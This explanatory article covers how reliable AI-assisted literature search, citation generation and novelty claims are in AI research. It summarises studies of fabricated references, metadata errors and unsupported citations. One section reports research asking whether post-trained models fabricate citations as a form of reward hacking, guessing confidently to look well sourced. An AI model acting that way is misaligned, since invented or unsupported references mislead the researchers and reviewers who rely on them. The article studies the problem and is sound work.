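# Reliability of AI-assisted literature review and novelty claims in AI research

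## What a literature review has to establish, and where AI assistants enter

A literature review describes what other people have already found out about a question. It can be an article in its own right, but in machine learning it is usually a "related work" section of about a page in a paper that reports something new. Machine learning researchers, including those who work on AI safety, now use language models to find papers, summarise them, write the section, and decide whether anyone has tried an idea before. How far to trust the results depends on what the review is for.

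A literature review credits earlier work in the related-work section, which matters because research careers depend on who did something first. It also supplies evidence. No paper proves everything itself, so some of its claims rely on experiments in the work it cites. If those experiments do not exist or had different results, the claims are unsupported. Finally, a review helps researchers avoid spending months on a question that someone else has answered.

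Most papers also make a novelty claim, a statement that an idea, method or result has not appeared before. No finite search can prove this, because a single overlooked paper would refute it. At most, authors can honestly report that they searched certain places with certain terms and found nothing.

### Four questions to ask of a citation

A paper might contain this sentence: "Halvorsen and Idowu (2025) showed that a monitoring model catches coding agents that cheat, but nobody has tested agents that know about the monitor." The first half is a citation, and the second half is a novelty claim. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs by itself, and the monitoring model is a second language model that reads over the agent's work. The authors and all the papers in this example are invented.

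To check that a cited work exists, a reader looks for its title in a bibliographic database or in the proceedings of the conference that the reference names. If no such paper exists, the reference is fabricated (many sources call it a hallucinated citation). If the search just finds nothing, the reference is unmatched, which is a weaker finding because the work may be a thesis or a workshop paper that the database does not cover. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reproduces a fabricated reference from a paper accepted at a leading AI conference. It cites an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and gives a journal, volume and page numbers. A working link does not prove that the cited work exists, since another reference that Ansari collected links to a real paper with a different title and different authors.

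A reference has a metadata error when the paper exists but details such as its year or author list are wrong. This does little harm as long as readers can still find the paper. Ansari describes a worse case, a reference to MuSR, a real paper on testing how language models reason, that omits two of its authors, adds someone who wasn't an author, and gives the wrong conference and year. The point at which a bad metadata error becomes a fabrication is a matter of convention. In *HalluCitation Matters*, a study of language-technology conferences, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) count a reference as hallucinated if they find no such work, or if they find a similar one but at least two key attributes, such as authors and venue, don't match. By that test the MuSR reference is a hallucination, although MuSR exists. Anyone comparing error rates across studies therefore has to check each study's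 definition first.

Citation support means that the cited work says what the citing sentence claims it says. Suppose the names and year are correct, but Halvorsen and Idowu tested their monitor on sixty transcripts into which they had written the cheating themselves, and it caught a little over half. "Catches coding agents that cheat" would then be too strong. No database lookup would reveal this, so a person or program has to open the paper, find the passage and compare it with the sentence.

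A review can also leave out a more relevant work. Suppose that in February 2026 Castellano and Wu posted a paper in which they did tell the agents about the monitor, but they called the agents "overseer-aware", so a search for "monitor" misses it. The second half of the sentence is then false, even if every entry in the reference list is correct. Checking the list more carefully would not reveal the omission, because the missing paper is not on it. Existence, details and support concern precision, the share of returned items that are correct, while omission concerns recall, the share of relevant papers that a search finds.

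Even if a search finds Castellano and Wu, a novelty check still requires judging how much their work overlaps with the idea. If they studied chat assistants rather than coding agents, reasonable people could disagree about whether anything in the idea is new.

These questions are in rough order of how long they take to answer, and reviewers have little time. Sakai and colleagues found a median of 39 references per paper across 17,842 papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reorganising peer review, assumes that a proper review takes two hours. A reviewer who spent those two hours checking 39 references would have about three minutes for each and no time to read the paper itself.

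### Why AI research strains the process

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review each paper before the organisers accept or reject it. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, took submissions for its 2026 meeting until 6 May, announced its decisions on 24 September and opened in December. By then the newest experiments in the programme were seven months old, and developers could already have replaced the models tested. The experiments will be older still when the next round of papers cites them.

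Authors avoid the delay by posting preprints, which anyone can read before (or without) peer review. Readers get the results sooner, but no reviewer has checked them. The same work may also appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, with slightly different titles or author lists, so metadata errors can arise even when no AI is involved.

Preprints also complicate the reviewer's own search. Reviewing is anonymous in both directions, but a reviewer looking for earlier work can easily find the submission itself with the authors' names on it. NeurIPS (2026) instructs reviewers not to actively look for such preprints. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-technology conferences, asks reviewers to search for related work only after they have drafted the review. This rule protects authors from bias, but it leaves the search for omitted work until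 last, when a busy reviewer is most likely to skimp on it.

The number of papers is the most obvious strain. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports 30,709 for 2026, a rise of 42% in one year. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had about 490 submissions in 2017 (*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, 2026) and 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). *Change the Funnel* forecasts more than 60,000 for ICLR 2027.

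Accepted papers alone are more than one person can follow. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report 7,896 accepted papers at NeurIPS, 6,352 at ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and 5,355 at ICLR. Reading all 19,603 abstracts in a year would mean reading more than fifty a day. Earlier work also includes papers that were not accepted, since ICLR keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions public.

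The effect of this growth on the quality of review is less clear. *Position* (2026), which argues for a reviewer credit system, says the volume of submissions has led to less attention for each paper and more rushed decisions. The staffing figures in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) partly support this. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of listed reviewers grew faster than submissions at both ICLR and NeurIPS, but the number of area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, did not keep up. Submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1 at ICLR and from 11.2 to 13.0 at NeurIPS.

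*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* describes two experiments that point the other way. NeurIPS found that roughly half of its acceptances would change if independent reviewers judged the same papers again. The proportion was still roughly half when the organisers repeated the experiment after submissions had grown more than five-fold, so review was already inconsistent when the conference was small. However, the repeat took place in 2021, when NeurIPS had less than a third of its 2026 submissions, and neither experiment measured whether reviewers caught missing references.

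The field's vocabulary also changes, and a reviewer who learned its keywords in spring 2026 would have been searching with a dated list by winter. Sokolov and Kogan compared the abstracts accepted at ICLR in April with those at NeurIPS in December. The shares mentioning coding agents and agent memory each more than doubled, while the share mentioning chain-of-thought (having a model write out its reasoning) fell by about 40%. Some of that may reflect differences in what the two conferences accept, and some of the counts are small. For example, the number of papers on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, rose from 6 to 22.

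Synonyms are a separate problem, and the literature on AI-assisted research has many. Ansari refers to fabricated or hallucinated citations, while Sakai and colleagues use the term "HalluCitation". Systems that do research on their own are described as "AI scientist", "AI-research agent" and "autoresearch". A keyword search for any one of these names misses papers that use only the others.

### What counts as earlier work

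Because so many papers appear at once, most conferences define a window of concurrent, or contemporaneous, work to cover papers that come out while an author is still writing. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set the cutoff at 1 March, about nine weeks before the deadline. Reviewers may not reject a submission based on a comparison with a paper that appeared online after that date. Authors should still cite and discuss such papers, and compare results where feasible. Any paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work whatever its date, and a submission very similar to a contemporaneous paper gets extra scrutiny for plagiarism. The same rule covers preprints and published papers, and the area chair settles disputes about dates.

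Other venues use different cutoffs. ACL Rolling Review treats a missing reference as a fault only if the work was highly relevant and had been published at least three months before the deadline, and posting a preprint does not count as publication. ICLR also counted only peer-reviewed publication for its 2025 conference. It described the window as four months in its guidance, but the dates it gave, 1 July and 1 October 2024, are three months apart.

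In the invented example, Castellano and Wu posted their preprint in February 2026, and no conference has published it yet. At NeurIPS it counts as prior work, so a reviewer may hold its omission against the paper that says "nobody has tested agents that know about the monitor". Under ACL Rolling Review, a reviewer may mention the omission only as a friendly suggestion. The quoted claim is false at both venues. A concurrent-work rule determines what a conference may fairly hold against an author, so a paper can satisfy the rule and still make a false novelty claim.

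The burden of proof also falls on the person who objects. NeurIPS tells reviewers who dispute novelty to provide references, and ACL Rolling Review lets authors report a review that calls their work "not novel" without citing any. These rules protect authors from lazy dismissals, but they also mean that an omission counts against a paper only if somebody finds the omitted work. A separate ICML rule, added in 2026, counts an author's other submissions to the same conference as prior work, to discourage people from splitting one idea into many papers.

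### The assistants

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. If a researcher asks it for papers on monitoring coding agents and gives it nothing else to work from, it generates an answer from patterns it learned in training. With retrieval, software first fetches documents from an index or the web and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use them in its answer. A deep research agent runs many searches by itself, choosing later ones based on earlier results, and writes a long report with citations.

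An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts in place of a human assessor. It might rate how original a proposed experiment is, or decide whether a cited paper supports a sentence. Such judges are common in end-to-end research systems, in which language models retrieve literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) examines 139 public software projects of this kind, including supporting tools and benchmarks. In 33 of them, a language model decides whether to accept a result, and another 19 combine a fixed test with an optional language-model check.

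The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole research papers, came with a benchmark of 500 conference papers for comparing its automated judge's scores with human ratings. The system's successor dropped the benchmark, and Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin classify the newer judge as uncalibrated.

Researchers now use AI assistants at most stages of a paper. Sakai and colleagues list writing help, literature search, citation recommendation, discussion of ideas and support for peer review, and note that writing help matters most to researchers whose first language is not English. Conference rules also suggest that this use is common. ICLR 2027 requires an AI use statement in every submission, and NeurIPS warns authors that there have been "many cases of hallucinated citations" in literature reviews and treats them as violations of its code of conduct.

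Sokolov and Kogan report that in 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report experiments, rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18%) without review after a check for AI-written text. This figure measures suspected AI writing in one small track, not how many authors used AI to search for papers. Readers cannot work out that share from the papers themselves, because NeurIPS asks authors to describe their use of language models when it is an important or unusual part of the method, and exempts editing help and basic coding assistance. A fabricated reference does not prove AI use either. Sakai and colleagues caution that an author may have copied it from a search engine or a reference manager that already contained the error.

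## Why language models invent references when they answer from memory

A language model that answers without retrieval has no list of papers to consult. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well, but the model keeps no copy of the text. It writes a reference the way it writes everything else, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

### How a model writes a reference

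At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the request and the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier tokens. A request about coding agents makes words such as "monitoring" likely in the title. The title then makes some surnames likelier than others, because particular people publish on the subject, and the title and authors together make some venues likelier. The layout is the easiest part to reproduce, since every reference list in the training text repeats it.

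If a paper is famous, the training text contains the same sequence of names and words thousands of times. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) shows that GPT-4.1 could list all twelve authors, in order, for the paper that introduced the vision transformer, which had more than 75,000 citations. If the training text mentions a paper only a few times, no continuation is much more likely than the others, but the model still has to produce one. Each token also becomes input for the next, so a wrong second author makes a wrong third author more likely. Nothing in this process checks the finished reference against a list of real papers.

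Small uncertainties add up quickly. Suppose a reference takes 30 tokens. If the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, the whole reference comes out right about 74% of the time. At 90% per token, that falls to about 4%. (Real tokens are not independent of each other, so this is only a rough guide.)

Invented references often combine real parts. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, it returned a nonexistent paper titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The title begins like that of a real 2005 article, two of the surnames come from a different article's author list, and the journal is real.

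### Which papers a model remembers

Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training text. GPT-4.1 supplied five references on each of twenty computer-science topics, and Niimi checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had metadata errors, and 17 matched no real paper.

For the papers that existed, Niimi measured how closely each generated reference resembled the true one, on a scale where 1 means identical. The fitted line was:

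similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Each tenfold increase in citations therefore went with a gain of about 0.2. The correlation was strong (r = 0.75).

Niimi also proposes that the model begins to recall particular records, instead of assembling likely parts, at about 90 citations, and that it reproduces them almost word for word from about 1,200. The second threshold is weaker than it sounds, because it is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster whose records were near-perfect, and the model got some far more famous papers wrong. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had over 12,000 citations, yet GPT-4.1 gave it the wrong venue, year and last author. The model can also mix up famous papers with similar titles. For one reference on generative adversarial networks, it kept the journal and most of the author list from a 2020 article but gave it a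 title that reads like a survey's.

Language models recall some parts of a reference more reliably than others. Titles and first authors were correct even for papers with fairly few citations, while co-authors and journal names only improved at around 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that web pages often mention a paper's title and first author but rarely give the other details outside a reference list.

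The accuracy of the year hardly depended on citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was most active. A simpler possibility is that the model followed the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a template with the year 2023. All four faulty records in Niimi's error analysis were dated 2023.

### Why the model answers anyway

Language models can decline to give a reference they only half-remember, but their training may discourage it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that standard training and evaluation reward confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, which is more than a blank scores. If a wrong answer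 lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

Naboulsi tested a related idea on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The experiment compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after post-training, which trains them to act as assistants. The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific literature and medicine, and a third of them had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training.

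Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models. Depending on the version of the analysis, it raised fabrication by 13 to 28 percentage points more than asking for an equally long answer did.

This would be expected if training rewarded answers for looking well sourced, but Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The increase was not concentrated in the questions where Naboulsi had predicted it would be, and models that had become better at following instructions could produce the same results. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show whether that reward was the cause.

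Training with search tools may have a similar effect. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, with search turned off, and finds that the newer models give far more references per answer and more fabricated ones. It conjectures that developers now reward models for citing retrieved sources, and that the models keep citing when they cannot search.

### Early experiments and Naser's audit

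Walters and Wilder (2023) made the first measurements in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Asai and colleagues (2024), who built the literature-search system OpenScholar, later reported that GPT-4o without search fabricated 78–90% of its references. They asked for recent literature, which is harder to recall, so the higher rate doesn't show that newer models had got worse.

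Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a much larger audit. Ten models from six developers answered prompts on 101 topics in four fields, producing 69,557 references. Naser's software looked up each one in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the best match out of 100:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year)

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. The title part is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A reference that scores 80 or more is confirmed, and in the main results Naser counts any reference below 80 as hallucinated.

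This test is strict about titles and lenient about authors. If a model gets the authors and year right but changes two words in an eight-word title, the real and generated titles share six of their ten distinct words. The reference scores 36 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, or 76 in total, and counts as hallucinated, although a reader could easily find the paper. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes.

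The choice of cut-off changes the results a great deal, as Naser's figures at two cut-offs show:

| Model | Not confirmed (score below 80) | No probable match (score below 65) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
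| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten | 41.7% | 17.4% |

More than half of the references that failed the stricter test scored between 65 and 79. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from that band, and it judged 71 to be genuine. It also judged 8 of 75 references that scored below 65 to be genuine. These counts are approximate because the checker was a language model, but the range of 11.4% to 56.8% clearly includes both fabricated references and garbled references to real papers.

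Newer models were not always better. The rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose by eight percentage points from Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5. In both families where Naser could compare sizes, the larger model did better.

Natural language processing and AI had the lowest rate of the four fields, at 26.6%, compared with 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes this to training text, which includes many AI preprints and blog posts but relatively little from the subscription journals where structural engineers publish.

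Naser also concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced", because the models gave no citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything, so the answers don't show what a model does when the user doesn't mention citations. Naboulsi's comparison is better evidence that requests for citations increase fabrication.

### Recent papers fail more often

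Naser asked ten models for either the most important papers on a topic or significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The models failed on 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for foundational work. All ten did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

Both rates are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, so the overall rate must include other references that were invented less often. These probably came from another kind of prompt, in which Naser gave the models a list of papers and told them to pick five. Models rarely invent references when they choose from papers shown to them. In a separate experiment of this kind, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports that no model invented more than 1.2% of its citations.

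Naser does not say which references the two higher rates cover, but they appear to be those that the models recalled from memory, which would make them a better guide to recall than the overall rate. If references picked from lists almost never failed, they would make up about a third of all the references, and every figure in the table would understate how often the models fail from memory. The 26.6% for AI would also be too low, and would rise to around 40% if a third of those references also came from lists.

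In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found an even steeper decline in accuracy. The share of references that they could not match to a real title rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. The models supplied these dates, so part of the rise may come from models putting recent years on invented papers. Some runs had online search turned on, but this made no consistent difference.

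The decline occurs because recent papers have had little time to attract the citations and blog posts that would fix them in a model's memory, and because papers that appeared after the developers collected the training text are missing from it.

This matters more in AI than in slower fields, because the work most likely to refute a novelty claim is often only a few months old. In the invented example from the previous section, Castellano and Wu posted their preprint in February 2026. A model trained on text from before then cannot cite it from memory, and a later model's training text may include it only once or twice. Either model could still list famous papers on related subjects, so its answer may look like a competent survey even though it omits the one paper that matters.

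### Filtering by agreement

Real references tend to recur across answers more often than invented ones, because an invented reference depends on which of many similarly likely tokens the model happened to pick. Naser proposes two filters that use this difference.

The first filter is to give several models the same prompt and keep only the references they agree on. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. The second filter is to give one model the same prompt several times and keep only the references that recur. Naser ran each prompt three times, and 28.6% of the references that appeared once matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

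These figures may be too optimistic for recall from memory. If they include the prompts with supplied lists, some of the agreement comes from models picking the same real papers off the same list. Models from one family also tend to agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, while most pairs shared 15–25%.

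The filters also discard real papers. About one in six of the titles that only a single model gave were real. The papers the filters keep are probably the better-known ones. Xu and colleagues found that the references that recurred most often in their runs were landmarks such as U-Net, an image-analysis network. Even before filtering, the typical confirmed reference in Naser's audit had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. Selecting references by agreement between models can therefore help someone who wants a reading list of classics, but it makes it harder to find an obscure preprint that has already tested a researcher's idea.

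Naser also trained a program to spot hallucinated references from their form alone. Given one confirmed and one unconfirmed reference, it ranked them correctly about 88% of the time, or 83% when the references came from a model it had not seen in training. One clue was that unconfirmed references had fewer authors and rarely included "et al.".

### Models released in 2026

Naser tested small and mid-sized models without search, and left out large models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. The earlier experiments used even older models. Newer and larger models do better but still make many mistakes about research papers.

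Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without search to supply it. Overall, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated, compared with 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. The test was hard because 50 of the passages had originally contained a fabricated reference, so there may have been no paper that fitted the gap exactly.

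Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Only one other model declined more than 3% of the time.

When a reference led to a real paper, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. The model typically gave the correct first author and invented the others, which fits Niimi's finding that first authors are easier to recall than co-authors.

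Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the title and abstract of each of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references per paper (*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*). The share of references that matched a database record rose from 78.3% with little reasoning before the answer to 84.8% with more. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and some of these unmatched references may be real papers that the databases don't cover. These results are encouraging, but the 1,000 papers all appeared in highly ranked journals between 1999 and 2021, so most of the relevant literature was old enough for the model to have learned it.

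Extra reasoning can also make references less accurate when a request is hard to satisfy. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for journal articles on AI topics where most of the important work appears at conferences. The prompt required them to fill in every field and did not let them decline. Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the journal restriction and listed real conference papers and preprints. With reasoning, they complied more often, partly by presenting conference papers as journal articles. For example, they listed Autoformer, a NeurIPS paper on forecasting, with an IEEE journal and invented volume and page numbers. The share of such references rose from 4.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% for Gemini. A researcher who wants real papers should therefore avoid demanding a particular type of venue, and should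 let the model return fewer papers than requested.

The best results for the newest models come from law. *NitiBench+* (2026) reports how often models cite sections of Thai statutes that do not exist when they answer from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 one of 4,940, and one version of Gemini 4 one of 3,692. Avoiding invented citations is much easier with statutes than with research papers. The number of laws is limited, and if a law has 200 sections, any number from 1 to 200 passes the test, even if that section is irrelevant. None of these studies tests the same models on references to research papers.

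## What search fixes, and the errors that remain

With retrieval, a model can copy a reference from a document in its input instead of recalling it from training. In the invented example, a search in March 2026 could find Castellano and Wu's preprint even if the model's training text ended a year earlier. The model can still copy the details incorrectly, attach the source to the wrong sentence or misdescribe its findings.

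### How OpenScholar works

OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, is a retrieval system for scientific questions. The team first tried a model with Google's search data. As Asai recalls in the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), that model sometimes cited less relevant papers, relied on a single one or picked up a blog post. The team therefore built its own index of 45 million open-access papers. OpenScholar answers a question in six steps:

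1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the papers into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers (an embedding). Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A retriever turns the question into numbers in the same way and fetches the closest passages. This can find a paper that uses different words from the question, such as "overseer-aware" instead of "monitor".
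3. A reranker, a second model that reads the question and a passage together, scores the fetched passages and keeps the best. It judges relevance better than the retriever but is too slow to run on the whole index.
4. A language model drafts an answer from those passages and puts a passage number after each statement.
5. The model writes comments on its own draft, for example that a topic is missing, and revises the answer. It can run more searches at this point.
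6. A last pass looks for statements that need a citation and lack one, and adds a supporting passage if the system has retrieved one.

The numbering in step 4 prevents fabricated references. The model writes only a number, such as "3", and the index supplies the title and authors. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), the team found no fabricated references in OpenScholar's answers on computer science or biomedicine. GPT-4o without search fabricated most of its references, and when it cited a real paper, the abstract usually didn't support the claim. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

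The team also built a benchmark of about 3,000 questions and 250 long answers by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. OpenScholar scored 6.1% higher on correctness than GPT-4o and 5.5% higher than PaperQA2, another literature tool, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026).

Sixteen scientists then compared AI answers with answers that PhD students and postdocs had written. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time when it ran in OpenScholar's pipeline, but only 32% of the time when it ran alone. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the pipeline.

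Length, as well as better evidence, may be part of the reason. The human answers averaged 424 words, while those from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447. The scientists mainly credited the AI answers with more breadth and depth, which are easier to achieve in a longer answer. The test shows that experts find these answers useful, but it doesn't establish that every sentence in them is correct.

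### Copying the details

General-purpose assistants with web search usually write out the whole reference themselves, which can introduce metadata errors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search on, asking for the references to 931 papers. Each prompt gave the paper's title and first author. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field.

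Each reference had about eight scored fields. If errors in those fields were independent, only about 23% of references would be fully correct (0.836 to the power of 8.2). The real figure is twice that because errors cluster in the same references. Sometimes the model gives the record of a different paper, so the author, title and venue are all wrong.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones, so search had not removed the models' dependence on memory. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training knowledge ended before either group, so Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the drop to search engines, which had not yet indexed the newest papers well.

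When the models revised their references against records from a bibliographic database, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the tool that fetched those records had also supplied much of the answer key.

### Links that lead nowhere

A dead link can mean that the model invented the address or that a real page has since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Their software requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for an archived copy. They counted the link as stale if there was a copy and as hallucinated if there wasn't.

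In this test of ten systems from 2024 and 2025, 3–13% of each system's links had no trace of ever having existed. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rates (3.0% and 3.2%), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest (13.3%). Including stale links, which had once existed, 5–18% were dead.

The two deep research agents in the sample apparently invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so this difference does not show that deep research causes invented links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the 5.4–8.8% of OpenAI's ordinary search models. Gemini's agent had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 4.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, the model it was built on. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but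 they could not inspect either system.

A system that copies addresses from a slightly outdated search index will cite some pages that no longer exist. Four OpenAI search models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had no such stale links, which suggests that they generated the bad addresses from memory. The evidence is thin, since each model had only about 18 to 35 dead links.

Rao and colleagues' test can overcount invented links, although they call their rates a lower bound. The archive is incomplete, and the test counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never copied it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this when it applied the same test to links that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had cited in conversations donated by 613 users. Some of the "hallucinated" links had come from the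 search engine's results, so the model can't have made them up.

Even with that overcount, the rate was only 1–2%. It was equally low when Amani and colleagues ran a set of prompts through 2026 models, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3. Newer systems may invent fewer links, although the prompts were everyday chat questions, not requests for literature reviews.

An invented link is less serious than a fabricated reference, because the cited paper may still be real. Dead links are also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let three models check their links with the urlhealth tool before answering, fewer than 1% of the final links were confirmed dead.

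### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link to a relevant paper looks trustworthy, so readers are less likely to notice when the paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often citations fail to support the text. They gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to write reports with citations on 130 research questions. Software paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was relevant to the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

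Twelve of the 14 models had working links more than 94% of the time. The results for the 11 commercial models were:

| Model | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 51.8% |
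| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer versions were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls (such as searches) two of the models could make. Support fell as the limit rose, while the links went on working and the pages stayed relevant:

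| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload, meaning that a model given more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

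Both models show the trend, so its direction is credible, but its size is uncertain. In the main benchmark, where commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, better than it did in this experiment at any limit above two calls. The 16.7% may therefore be a fluke. The samples may also have been small, since Claude's percentages at limits of 10, 50 and 70 calls would fit as few as 39 to 49 citations each.

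### How far to trust the support scores

The judge may have marked some good citations as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters before the relevance check. They describe the cut only for that check, but both checks used the same fetched text, so it probably applied to both. In a research paper, 5,000 characters covers the abstract and part of the introduction. If a report correctly stated that Halvorsen and Idowu used sixty transcripts, but that number appeared only in the methods section, the judge would have found no support for it.

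The cut could also partly explain why scores fell with more searching. A report based on two tool calls may contain mostly general claims that an abstract can support, while longer research turns up details from deep inside documents. The pairing software may have lowered scores too, because it assigned uncited sentences the next citation in the passage, which may not have been intended to cover them all.

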